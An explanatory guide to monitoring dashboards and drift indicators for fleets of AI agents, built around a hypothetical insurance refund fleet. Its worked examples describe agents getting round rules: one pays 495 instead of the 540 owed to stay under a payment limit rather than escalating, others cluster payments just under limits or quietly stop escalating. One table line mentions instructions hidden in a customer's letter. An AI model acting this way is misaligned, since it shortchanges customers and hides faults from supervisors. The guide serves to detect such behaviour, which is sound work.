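# Monitoring dashboards and drift indicators for supervising many autonomous AI agents

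## What it takes to supervise many agents

A monitoring dashboard is a screen that shows how a group of AI agents has been behaving, so that the person responsible for them can notice trouble without reading every decision. Many of the numbers on it are drift indicators, which change when agents start to behave differently. Supervisors need these tools because agents make decisions much faster than anyone can read them. A small team may be responsible for hundreds of agents, and no one will ever see most of what those agents do.

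### The basic terms

Here, an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools (databases, payment systems, email) with limited human direction. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary programs more precisely. An ordinary program executes steps written beforehand, while an agent chooses its steps as it runs, based on its goal, memory and available tools. By this definition, software that keeps a group of servers in a set state by fixed rules is not an agent, however little attention it needs. Engineers can inspect a fixed rule before it goes live, but an agent has no finished plan to inspect. Its supervisor, a person who is responsible for its conduct and can change or stop it, therefore has to study what it does.

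A fleet is all the agents that one supervisor or team is responsible for. Every agent run should leave a trace, a stored record of its inputs, tool calls, results and outcome. An agent's decision stream is the sequence of its decisions over time.

Anomalies and drift are easy to confuse because both are departures from a baseline, the reference period or set of behaviour against which somebody compares the agent. An anomaly is a single event or short episode that the baseline does not predict, while drift is a lasting change. If an agent normally approves 70 of every 100 refund claims and one Tuesday approves 95, that is an anomaly. If it approves 70 in March, 74 in April and 79 in May, it may be drifting. Neither has to be a fault, since a storm can bring in a run of sound claims. Saying that an agent "has drifted" means very little without a reference, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*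 (2026) also defines drift as divergence from an explicit one, such as a goal, a plan or a policy.

An escalation is a case that an agent or a rule hands to a person to decide. An alert is a case or pattern that a monitoring system flags for a person's attention. An agent that escalates a case has recognised that the case is hard, but an alert comes from outside the agent, so it can cover a decision the agent treated as routine.

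### Three ways of overseeing an agent

A person can approve an agent's actions before they take effect, watch the agent at work and interrupt it, or review afterwards what it did. Writers on the subject often describe the approver as "in the loop" and the others as "on the loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes from Baum and Laux a causal account of the difference, in which the process produces no output without the person in the loop but would run anyway without the person on the loop, who stands outside it and can correct it. Baum and Laux count only the corrective role as oversight proper. If an agent issues refunds, for example, they stop when the approver leaves but continue when the reviewer does, and it may be weeks before anybody notices that no one is reviewing them.

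Approval gives the strongest control but is the slowest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping under a heavy load. It also protects only against what the approver can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a tool call. A supervisor might agree to "refund the unused months of this policy" and never learn that the agent entered 4,100 instead of 410.

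A person watching an agent live can catch a mistake early if they keep up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users often cannot, because the record of an agent's work is long, dense and scattered across components that may change or disappear. Vigilance also fades over a long watch. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) raises the more basic problem that both the in-the-loop and on-the-loop models were developed around systems with identifiable moments for a person to step in. It cites a consensus paper from a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, which accepts that real-time oversight "may be infeasible" for highly autonomous systems and looks to guardrails that developers build in before deployment.

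Review afterwards scales better, because reviewers choose what to read and when, but by then any harm has already happened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a position "over the loop", where a person sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance but sees individual harm late. The supervisor of a large fleet works this way for much of the day. The same work recommends layering the arrangements by stakes. For example, refund claims above a certain sum could wait for a person's approval, while smaller ones go straight through and reviewers look at some of them later.

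People have mostly supervised deployed systems closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. This approach is sensible for one agent but does not scale to hundreds, as the arithmetic below shows.

### A fleet of 200 refund agents

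A hypothetical insurance company has 200 agents that decide refund claims, each making 100 decisions a day. Four supervisors are responsible for the agents. Each supervisor has six hours a day for review, and a careful review takes four minutes.

| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 200 agents × 100 | 20,000 |
| Reviews per supervisor a day | 360 minutes ÷ 4 | 90 |
| Reviews by the whole team a day | 4 × 90 | 360, or 1.8% of decisions |
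| Supervisors needed to review everything | 20,000 ÷ 90 | about 222 |
| Escalations a day | 1% of 20,000 | 200 |
| Reviews left for everything else | 360 − 200 | 160 |

Reviewing every decision would take more supervisors than there are agents, so the company might as well have people decide the claims. Supervisors can use the 160 spare reviews to check about 0.8% of the 19,800 decisions that no agent escalated, or less than one decision per agent per day. If the escalation rate rises from 1% to 1.8%, escalations will take up all the review time, and nobody will check the other decisions.

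Suppose that one agent starts paying ten wrong claims a day out of its hundred, and escalates none of them. If the supervisors pick their 160 cases at random, they will find one of those wrong payments about once every twelve days. By then the agent will have made about 120 of them, and the supervisor who finds one will have nothing to show that it is part of a pattern. However the team divides its 360 reviews, reading cases one by one will not be enough. The supervisors also need evidence from all 20,000 decisions at once.

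Accuracy alone seems to be a poor guide to how many people a fleet needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a comparison made with READY, a method for measuring how much human oversight agents need. The two systems differed by only 0.3 points in unaided accuracy, but to reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At the refund fleet's volume, those shares would mean about 87 and 66 supervisors. The tasks were different from refund handling, however, so these figures should not be used to staff a refund desk.

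*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point where agents' output exceeds what people can properly review "oversight saturation" and notes that it can set in long before any visible failure. At the refund company, everything would look fine because supervisors would clear the escalation queue by evening and customers would get their answers. Foster describes supervising hundreds of agents as deciding which of them deserve scarce attention.

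### Supervisory control and fan-out

Engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago with remotely operated machines in space, under the sea and in nuclear plants. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a history covering 1940 to 1985, describes how operators moved from handling the controls to supervising a computer that handles them. In this "supervisory control", the person plans the work, teaches the plan to the machine, monitors its execution, diagnoses failures, takes over when necessary and learns from the experience. In the last of Sheridan's six stages, one person supervises several such processes at once.

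How many is several? Robotics researchers answered with a quantity named fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build it from two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time a person must then spend on it. Dividing interaction effort by the sum of the two gives the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

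fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) ÷ interaction effort

A robot that runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of instruction takes up a tenth of its operator's time, so one operator can handle ten. Olsen and Goodrich treat such a figure as a theoretical limit. The time spent on interaction includes choosing which robot to attend to and understanding its situation, and both get harder as the number of robots grows.

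Each agent in the refund fleet escalates one case a day, which takes four of a supervisor's 360 minutes. The neglect time is therefore 356 minutes, and the formula gives a fan-out of 360 ÷ 4 = 90. Four supervisors could handle the escalations from 360 agents, which is more than enough for a fleet of 200. But with 360 agents, they would spend all their time on escalations and review none of the other 35,640 decisions made that day.

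The fan-out formula is more misleading when agents fail without showing it. Suppose the agents become worse at recognising hard cases and escalate once every two days instead of daily. Their apparent neglect time roughly doubles, and the fan-out rises to 180. If they never escalated anything, the fan-out would be infinite. A manager who staffed by the formula would therefore cut supervision when the agents needed more of it.

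Neglect time is hard to measure when a failing agent keeps working. In Olsen and Goodrich's simplest example, a robot drives until it hits a tree and stops, so the failure is easy to see. A refund agent that misreads the policy terms keeps closing its hundred claims a day. Olsen and Goodrich recognized that measures of current effectiveness "can be very wrong", giving the example of a robot that quickly approaches its target while heading into a dead end. Their human operators often noticed such problems and stepped in before the robot detected anything, because they could see the wider map. A supervisor responsible for 20,000 decisions a day has no such view unless someone builds one.

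Later researchers found other reasons to think the formula is too generous. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that it assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator believes it can. In a validation study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out. The new model implies that as the gap between the two durations grows, the number of robots a person actually manages falls further below the theoretical limit. When agents fail silently, supervisors have very little evidence to correct what they believe. Fan-out is still a fair upper limit on how many agents' escalations a team can answer, but for oversight it is more useful to know how long a fault can run before a person learns of it.

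### How far monitoring has got in 2026

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), as NIST AI 800-4. It defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement of a system once it is in at least partial working operation. The survey covers the AI system and the components it directly interacts with, but not wider matters such as economic trends. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The survey sorts this material into six categories, and the right-hand column below adds examples from the refund fleet.

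| Category | Question it asks | Example in the refund fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of decisions that match the policy terms |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Claims that time out when the payment system is slow |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and its output good? | Whether a supervisor can tell from a trace why an agent refused a claim |
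| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Instructions to the agent hidden in a customer's letter |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and directives? | Refusals that omit a notice the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether one group of customers meets more wrongful refusals |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and none is devoted to whether human reviewers catch the faults they are shown. Human factors comes closest. It made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers' content, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that research has neglected it.

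They conclude that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still "nascent". Several of the obstacles they list would affect the refund company directly. Practitioners struggle to detect drift, and many have no agreed baseline or threshold to measure it against. Logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure. Correct answers for checking the system's output are late, expensive or nonexistent, and human monitoring does not grow as fast as the systems. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. This evidence comes from testimony and literature review, gathered largely in 2025 and about generative AI in general. It shows what practitioners lack but does not test any remedy for a fleet of agents.

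Srikumar and Nguyen argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, an opinion piece from July 2026, that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the volume at which companies now deploy them. Logging every step costs too much, the records are split among companies that do not share them, and a flagged case still needs a reviewer who knows the business. Meanwhile, the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

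Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to monitor most heavily where the stakes are highest. They argue that companies should not rely on restricting what agents can do instead of monitoring them, because restrictions alone only work for failures that somebody predicted. A cap on the size of each payment would stop a refund agent from mistakenly sending a single refund of 50,000, but not a thousand wrong refunds of 50 each.

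## Recording decisions and choosing indicators

A dashboard counts things recorded in the traces, so it can't show anything that wasn't recorded. For example, if the traces leave out the prompt version, no one can tell later whether a jump in refusals began with a new prompt.

### One refund decision as a record

Suppose the refund agents may pay up to 500 without a person's approval. A customer cancels a policy that cost 1,080 a year with six months left, so the company owes 540. The trace below shows what one agent did with the claim.

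| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Claim 48213, 12 May, 10:42 |
| Agent and version | refund-agent-117, version 3.2 |
| Model requested, model that answered | Model A, Model A (April build) |
| Prompt version | 41 |
| Task type | Cancelled policy, unused months |
| Tool call 1 | Look up policy 7730 → premium 1,080, six months unused |
| Tool call 2 | Calculate refund (1,080, six months) → 540 |
| Tool call 3 | Pay refund (540) → refused |
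| Rule check | Payment limit of 500: failed |
| Tool call 4 | Pay refund (495) → paid |
| Rule check | Payment limit of 500: passed |
| Escalation | None |
| Human response | None |
| Final outcome | Closed after 41 seconds. Added 21 May: customer complained, company paid the missing 45 |

The agent should have handed this claim to a person. Instead, it paid an amount that the rule allowed, and on 12 May the run looked like any other closed claim. Somebody can find the fault only by comparing the 540 from the second tool call with the 495 in the fourth, so the trace must include the arguments and results of tool calls as well as their names.

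The version fields help supervisors trace a change in behaviour to its cause, since the company can change the agent's software, model and prompt separately. The model that answered may also differ from the one the agent requested. Even recording both names may not reveal a change, because users may not know when a vendor updates a model's weights (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Large language models require a new form of oversight*).

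The final outcome arrived nine days late and from a different department. Someone must therefore be able to add to a trace after the run ends, and the complaints desk must store the claim number. The trace might also include the agent's summary of its reasons, but that summary needs checking like anything else the agent produces.

### Nested spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Engineers usually store a trace as a set of nested spans. A span is the record of one operation, with its start, end, status and a list of labelled values called attributes. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives monitoring tools a common format, publishes standard names for the spans and attributes of AI agents. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an `invoke_agent` span covers the agent's run, with a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span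 for each tool call. The refund run would look like this:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent-117
    chat
    execute_tool look_up_policy
    chat
    execute_tool calculate_refund
    chat
    execute_tool pay_refund        error: over limit
    chat
    execute_tool pay_refund
    chat
```

A program can count the steps in this run, time each one and find the step that failed. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises developers to copy the error from a failed tool call to the span above it, so that someone looking only at the top line can see that something went wrong. A later version of OpenTelemetry added the `invoke_workflow` span, which could enclose both runs if one agent read the customer's letter and another decided the claim.

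The only information the conventions require in every agent span is the operation and the model's provider. Developers should include the agent's version, the conversation identifier and the requested model when they have them. The conventions also recommend token counts, which measure how much text the model reads and writes. Messages are opt-in because they probably contain personal data, but they also hold the arguments and results of tool calls. A company that doesn't record them may know that an agent called the payment tool twice but not know the amounts.

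In the April 2026 version, the agent-span tables have no attribute for the prompt version, rule checks, escalations, the human response or the final outcome. The refund company would have to define those fields itself, and they are the ones its supervisors need most. The standard event for evaluation results could carry a reviewer's verdict on a decision.

The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. The old page contains only a notice directing visitors to the new repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*).

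Some names have already changed. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to a database vendor's account of the successive versions (Greptime, 2026). A chart that queries the old name will return no data once the agents use the new one. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) warns that such mismatches appear on dashboards as zeros, with no error message.

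Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, reviewed how different tools apply the conventions and found several faults that would distort an indicator. One tool sent every value as text, so token counts needed converting before anyone could add them up. Another recorded tool calls as attributes of the agent's span instead of giving them their own spans, which would make a count of tool spans far too low. Running two recording tools at once can also produce duplicate spans. His ranking is personal and dates from May 2026, and developers may have fixed some of these faults since, but his advice to inspect the raw spans before trusting a chart takes little effort to follow. Storing the version of the conventions in each trace would also help, as would computing each indicator under both the old and new versions for a few days when the version changes.

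### Cost, fragmented logs and coverage

Storing full text takes a lot of space when agents take many steps. An agent usually sends the model the whole conversation so far at every call, so a trace that stores every input stores the early messages repeatedly. If each step adds 4 kilobytes, the five model calls in the refund run take up 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 + 20 = 60 kilobytes, and the fleet produces 1.2 gigabytes a day. An agent that made fifty calls would need about 5.1 megabytes per run, which is 85 times the storage for ten times the calls. Storing each message once and linking to it avoids most of this duplication. Ubuntu's *Building a dry-run mode for the OpenTelemetry Collector* describes storage bills that rival the cost of computing, though it gives no figures.

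Discarding whole traces saves more but does more damage. Some systems decide whether to keep a trace as it starts. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that can matter for that choice, including the operation, provider and requested model, but none of these reveals whether the run will go wrong. Keeping only the runs that end in an error would miss the 495 payment, which ended normally. It would also discard the ordinary runs needed to compute a rate.

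The refund company could keep the short structured fields for all 20,000 decisions a day and delete the full text after two months, except in disputed cases. Customers' letters contain private information, so the company needs a policy on what to remove from the text, where it may go and who can read it. Wang recommends writing this policy before turning on text capture. CNCF's *The Signal in the Storm* (2025), a post from the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, argues that collecting more data can create an illusion of control while making a system harder to understand.

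The refund record above would come from at least four places: the agent's software, the model provider, the payment system and the complaints desk. All four need a shared identifier, such as the claim number, before anyone can join their entries. Each agent also needs its own name. If all 200 were called "refund-agent", the company could compute an average for the fleet but not see that agent 117 was drifting. Honeycomb recommends that when one agent hands work to another, the calling agent record the handover and each agent then record its own steps under its own name.

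Coverage is the share of agent activity that the company records at all:

coverage = runs with a usable trace ÷ runs that took place

Trace coverage is the share of decisions that have a trace. The total number of decisions has to come from outside the tracing system, or runs that were never traced will be left out of both counts. The refund company can use its claims system for this. If that system shows 20,000 decisions on a day with 19,000 traces, coverage is 95%, but the missing 1,000 could be the entire output of ten agents. The company therefore needs to compute coverage for each agent. It also needs to compute coverage for each important field. If an update stops 40% of traces from recording rule checks, the number of blocked payments will seem to fall by about 40%, and somebody may mistake that for an improvement.

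Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Troubleshooting* lists four points where data can disappear without an error: the application, the software kit that produces the spans, the collector that forwards them and the system that stores them. An empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the reporting stopped (OpenTelemetry, 2026), so a dashboard should show "no data" differently from zero. One way to tell them apart is to have every agent send a small signal at fixed intervals, even when it has no work.

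Some agents may be missing from the inventory. Kellogg and colleagues worry that hospital staff will build private tools and never report them. The refund company could look for missing agents by checking for payments that match no registered agent or employee.

### Indicators of outcome, process and override

The table gives the basic indicators for the first three families, with one way in which each can mislead.

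| Family | Indicator | Formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Completion rate | Runs finished ÷ runs started | Wrong payments finish too |
| Outcome | Error rate | Wrong decisions ÷ decisions reviewed | Depends on how reviewers chose the cases |
| Outcome | Reversal rate | Decisions later reversed ÷ decisions made in the same week | Recent weeks look better because complaints are still on their way |
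| Process | Steps per decision | Model and tool calls ÷ decisions | Falls when agents skip a check |
| Process | Retry rate | Repeated calls ÷ all calls | Mixes slow systems with attempts to get round a rule |
| Process | Tool mix | Calls to one tool ÷ all tool calls | Changes when different claims come in |
| Process | Cost per decision | Money or tokens ÷ decisions | A new price can look like new behaviour |
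| Override | Override rate | Decisions a person changed ÷ decisions a person reviewed | Falls when reviewers stop checking |

Completion is the easiest outcome to measure and the least informative. In *A Survey on AgentOps*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) discuss a definition of the faulty step in a failed run as the step that, if corrected, would have let the run succeed. They find this definition too narrow, partly because an agent can complete a task and still give a wrong answer. The 495 payment is an example. Replacing the fourth tool call with an escalation would have corrected the error, but a system that counts closed claims as successes has no failed run to investigate.

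The error rate is more useful, as long as the cases come from a random sample. Suppose supervisors find 40 faults in 200 escalated claims and three in 160 claims drawn at random from the rest. The error rate is 20% for escalated claims, which are harder and make up only 1% of the fleet's work, and about 1.9% for the other 99%. Combining the two samples gives 43 ÷ 360, or about 12%, which describes neither group. The reversal rate has a different bias. It undercounts overpayments, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain.

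Many teams would like another AI model to judge the decisions, since it could read all 20,000, but an error rate from an unchecked judge measures only how much the two models disagree. Kellogg and colleagues include AI judges among their proposed metrics but insist that people validate each judge for every quality it scores and keep checking it afterwards.

Process indicators are available within seconds and need no reviewer, but none of them shows whether a decision was right. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, point out that an agent can take different paths from the same starting point. Validation therefore has to establish how much variation is acceptable, and a departure from the usual path is only a reason to check the decision. Tool mix is often the most informative of the four process indicators. If agents looked up the policy in 99% of cancelled-policy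 claims last month and do so in 91% now, they are deciding some claims without reading the terms. Comparing within one task type, as here, removes most of the effect of a changing workload.

Kellogg and colleagues suggest measuring tokens and cost per unit of time to understand usage, and per query to detect possible changes in the model's behaviour. OpenTelemetry's total for input tokens includes cached tokens, which providers often sell at a discount, so more caching can lower the bill without any change in the agents' behaviour.

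The override rate depends on both the agents and their reviewers. It can fall from 10% to 4% because the agents improved or because tired supervisors began approving everything, and telling these causes apart requires indicators of the reviewers' behavior. The size of each change also matters, because the override rate counts correcting a payment by 5 the same as stopping one of 5,000. Kellogg and colleagues list edit distance, which measures how much a person altered a text, alongside the acceptance rate. For refunds, the equivalent measure is the difference in amount.

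### Escalation rate, precision and recall

The escalation rate is the number of escalated cases divided by the total number of decisions. At the refund company it has been 1%, or 200 cases a day. If it falls to 0.5%, a supervisor cannot tell from the rate alone whether the agents have become better at settling claims or have stopped escalating claims they cannot settle.

Two further measures separate these explanations:

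escalation precision = escalated cases that needed a person ÷ all escalated cases

escalation recall = escalated cases that needed a person ÷ all cases that needed a person

Both depend on how the team defines "needed a person". Mirto and colleagues give "escalate appropriately" as an example of a goal that is partial and depends on context, so the team should write down its criteria before counting. At the refund company, a claim might need a person if the amount owed exceeds the agent's limit, the documents contradict each other or the policy terms do not cover the situation.

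| Per day | Before | Agents improved | Agents stopped asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Escalated | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Escalation rate | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Needed a person | 240 | 100 | 240 |
| Needed a person and escalated | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 62.5% | 90% | 37.5% |
| Needed a person but not escalated | 90 | 10 | 150 |

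In the "improved" column, a new version can read scanned documents that used to go to a person, so fewer claims need human review. In the last column, the claims are as hard as before, but the agents decide 150 claims a day that they should have escalated. Precision rises to 90% in both columns, so a supervisor who tracked only the escalation rate and precision would see either result as an improvement.

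Precision is easy to measure because the supervisors read every escalated case. Recall is harder because the missed cases are among the 19,900 that the agents did not escalate. With 100 escalations a day instead of 200, the supervisors have time to review 260 of these a day, or 1,300 over five days. If they choose them at random, they should find about ten missed escalations when the agents have stopped asking, and probably one or none when the agents have improved.

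Ten missed cases in 1,300 reviews would suggest about 153 a day across the fleet (10 ÷ 1,300 × 19,900). Recall would then be about 90 ÷ (90 + 153), or 37%. An estimate based on ten cases is rough and assumes that reviewers recognise missed escalations, but it is good enough to distinguish 37% recall from 90%.

High recall is no use by itself either. Agents that escalated everything would have perfect recall but a precision of 1.2%, and the company would again need 222 supervisors. In the "before" column, 50 needless escalations a day take up 200 minutes of review time. The company has to weigh that time against the damage from wrong payments in the 90 missed cases before choosing a target for either measure.

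### Compliance stress

In the example record, a rule conflicted with the task by blocking the payment the customer was owed, and the agent paid a smaller one. Compliance stress is a working term for signs of such conflict, not for anything an agent feels. The term has no standard definition, but a team can build one from four indicators, all taken from the trace.

| Component | Formula | How it can mislead |
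|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions | Actions a rule refused ÷ actions attempted | Falls when agents learn to stay just inside the rule |
| Retries after refusal | Refused actions followed by another attempt at the same task ÷ refused actions | Some retries correct a real mistake |
| Exception requests | Requests to set a rule aside ÷ decisions | A fall may mean that agents have stopped asking |
| Actions just under a limit | Payments of 450–500 ÷ payments of 400–450 | A common premium can produce refunds in that range |

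A retry after a refusal can fix a mistake or get around the rule. If an agent enters 4,100 instead of 410, the rule refuses the payment and the agent retries with 410, the retry corrects a real error. The agent that changed 540 to 495 altered a correct figure to satisfy the limit. Comparing the second attempt with the calculated refund distinguishes the two cases, which is another reason to record the results of tool calls.

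Suppose the company lowers the limit from 1,000 to 500, and that the agents keep notes from one run to the next.

| Per day | Before the change | First week | Sixth week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked payments | 40 | 300 | 60 |
| Retries after refusal | 10 (25%) | 180 (60%) | 45 (75%) |
| Exception requests | 30 | 90 | 20 |
| Payments of 450–500 for each payment of 400–450 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.75 |

By the sixth week, blocked payments and exception requests have almost returned to normal, but the last row shows that payments have piled up just under the limit. The agents probably still face claims they cannot pay in full and have stopped attempting payments the rule would block. A supervisor with only the charts of blocked payments and exception requests would think the agents had settled into the new rule. The supervisors should compare some of the payments just under the limit with the amounts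 owed.

Showing the four components side by side for each rule is more useful than adding them into one score, because the right response may be to change the rule. If most of the blocked payments were correct, a limit of 500 is too low for this work, or the agents need an easier way to ask for approval. Any weights in a combined score would also be arbitrary, and here the two falling components would partly hide the two rising ones. There is no accepted threshold for any of the four, so a company would have to check its own past faults to see whether the components rise before trouble starts.

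### Early warnings, and indicators used as targets

A lagging indicator, such as the reversal rate, measures harm that has already happened. A leading indicator changes earlier and gives the supervisor a chance to act. In the example, the customer complained nine days after the payment. By then the agent had made about 900 more decisions. If the fault was in a prompt that all the agents shared, it could have affected all 180,000 decisions the fleet had made in that time. The trace had recorded the refused payment and the retry within a minute.

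Early indicators may not predict anything. A rise in steps per decision could come before a wave of wrong payments, or it could mean that customers are sending longer letters. Supervisors can test this by checking old traces to see whether past rises came before reversals. There is little published research on this. Mirto and colleagues sorted 262 papers on validating agents and found 105 mainly about behaviour and only 14 about temporal validity, meaning whether evidence gathered before deployment still holds as an agent's memory, software and work change. These counts do not measure the papers' quality.

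Leading indicators are also attractive targets for managers because they respond quickly. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose a manager promises to halve the escalation rate. The quickest way is to add a line to the prompt telling agents to escalate only when strictly necessary. The rate would fall the same day, but recall, the share of cases needing escalation that agents actually escalate, would probably fall too.

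Even if nobody cheats, an indicator can look its best when it has stopped measuring what the company cares about. A developer might test ten prompts and keep the one with the fewest blocked payments. If one prompt leads agents to pay 495 when they owe 540, it will score very well, and the developer will select it without knowing why it did so.

Pairing each target with a measure that gets worse when someone takes the shortcut is a partial defence. For example, a team can track escalation recall alongside the escalation rate. It also helps if the people who tune the prompts have no say in which cases reviewers draw for the random audit, and do not tune against its results. Good audit results are much harder to get by accident, because a reviewer compares each payment with what the customer was owed.

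### Grouping indicators by capability

Most dashboards group indicators by task, for example with one panel for cancelled policies and another for duplicate payments. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping them by capability instead. A capability is a general skill, such as summarizing or extracting information, that the same model uses in many tasks.

Their argument starts with how older medical software failed. Developers trained a model for one task, such as predicting sepsis, on data from a particular population, and its performance declined as patients changed. It therefore made sense to monitor each model on its own task. A large language model isn't trained for one hospital task in one population, so it may not decline in the same way. However, a weakness in such a model can affect every task that draws on the same skill.

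They illustrate this with an imagined hospital that uses a model to summarize hospital stays, draft consultation notes and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally flag missing information in all three tasks, but too rarely for the problem to stand out in any one of them. Pooling the reports reveals that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. The hospital then shortens long inputs before they reach the model, which fixes the problem in all three tasks.

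The refund fleet could apply the same method to errors in reading customers' letters. Suppose three task types each normally produce two misread dates a week, and one week they produce five, four and five. A rise from two to five in a single task could easily be chance, but a rise in the total from six to fourteen is harder to dismiss and points to something the tasks share, such as the model or the software that scans the letters.

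Pooling can also hide a fault. If ten task types each normally produce two misread dates and one of them jumps to eight, the total rises only from 20 to 26. Someone watching the pooled figure might miss a change that the supervisor of that one task would notice at once. It can be hard to tell which capability failed, too, since one refund decision involves reading a letter, classifying the claim and applying the policy terms. Kellogg and colleagues accept that their list of capabilities is incomplete, that one fix may not suit every task and that very high-risk uses still need their own monitoring. They illustrate their proposal with an invented example, and no hospital trial has yet shown that it catches more faults than monitoring by task.

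If each trace records both the task type and the capabilities involved, the refund company can compute the same indicator for each task type and for each capability. It can also keep a separate panel for any task where a single wrong decision would do serious harm.

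## Telling drift from ordinary variation

A fleet of refund agents that averages 200 escalations a day may produce 187 on Monday and 216 on Tuesday even when nothing is wrong. A supervisor needs to catch the start of a real change without wasting review time on every movement like this. Factories faced the same problem with machine parts, and most of the methods below come from industrial quality control.

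The team first chooses a baseline and measures how much the indicator normally varies around it. It then picks a test that suits the change it is worried about and decides how many false alarms it can tolerate. It looks for a cause only after the test has signalled. Starting with a rule like "alert us if escalations rise by 10%" skips the first two steps. At the refund company, that rule would go off by chance about every two weeks.

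### The baseline and its normal variation

A test for drift can show that behaviour has changed, but not whether it was right to begin with. If the agents underpaid 2% of claims throughout March and the team uses March as its baseline, the test will not signal while they continue to underpay 2%. The baseline should be a period whose decisions people have sampled and found acceptable. It should also match the conditions of the period being tested. If the fleet decides only 12,000 claims on a Sunday, the team should expect 120 escalations that day, and a test built around 200 would signal every weekend.

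The usual measure of variation is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical day falls from the average. Suppose each of the day's 20,000 decisions has the same 1% chance of escalation, independently of the others. Then:

standard deviation = √(20,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = √198 ≈ 14

On about two days in three, the count will fall between 186 and 214. These assumptions rarely hold exactly, so the team should also compute the standard deviation of the actual daily counts over the baseline period. If it is 25, the team should use 25.

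### Shewhart charts

The simplest test is the Shewhart chart, named after the engineer Walter Shewhart. It plots each day's value against two fixed limits, usually three standard deviations ("three sigma") from the baseline average:

limits = 200 ± 3 × 14.07 ≈ 158 and 242

The standard way to judge such a chart is its average run length, the average number of days before it signals. If nothing has changed, a normally distributed count falls outside three-sigma limits on about 0.27% of days, so the average run length is 1 ÷ 0.0027, or about 370 days, which means roughly one false alarm a year.

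If the average rises to 220 a day and stays there, the standard deviation becomes 14.8 and the chance of a count above 242 is about 6.5% a day. The chart will take about 15 days on average to signal (1 ÷ 0.065), but in one case out of twenty the wait would be longer than six weeks. The calculation assumes that the rise is sudden, the volume of claims is constant, the decisions are independent and the team knows the true baseline.

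A Shewhart chart is slow here because it compares each day with the limit separately. Ten days in a row at 225 would look suspicious, but none of them crosses the limit. Some teams add rules that trigger an alarm after a run of points on one side of the average. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on monitoring a process after its baseline is set, warns that such rules also make false alarms much more frequent.

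### CUSUM and EWMA charts

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small departures instead of discarding them. To detect a rise, the team starts a running sum at zero and updates it daily:

new sum = max(0, old sum + today's count − baseline − allowance)

The allowance is the daily excess that the team ignores, and it is usually half of the change worth detecting. At the refund company, 20 extra escalations a day would take 80 minutes to review. If this is the smallest rise the team cares about, the allowance is 10. On an ordinary day the count is below 210, so the sum shrinks or stays at zero. If the count rises to 220 and stays there, the sum grows by about 10 a day. The chart signals when the sum passes a threshold, here 56, or about four standard deviations.

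An EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart instead plots an average in which recent days count most:

new average = λ × today's count + (1 − λ) × old average

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 1, the result is a Shewhart chart, and if it is close to 0, the chart behaves much like a CUSUM, as Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* explains. Once the chart has been running for a while, its limits are:

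limits = baseline ± L × standard deviation × √(λ ÷ (2 − λ))

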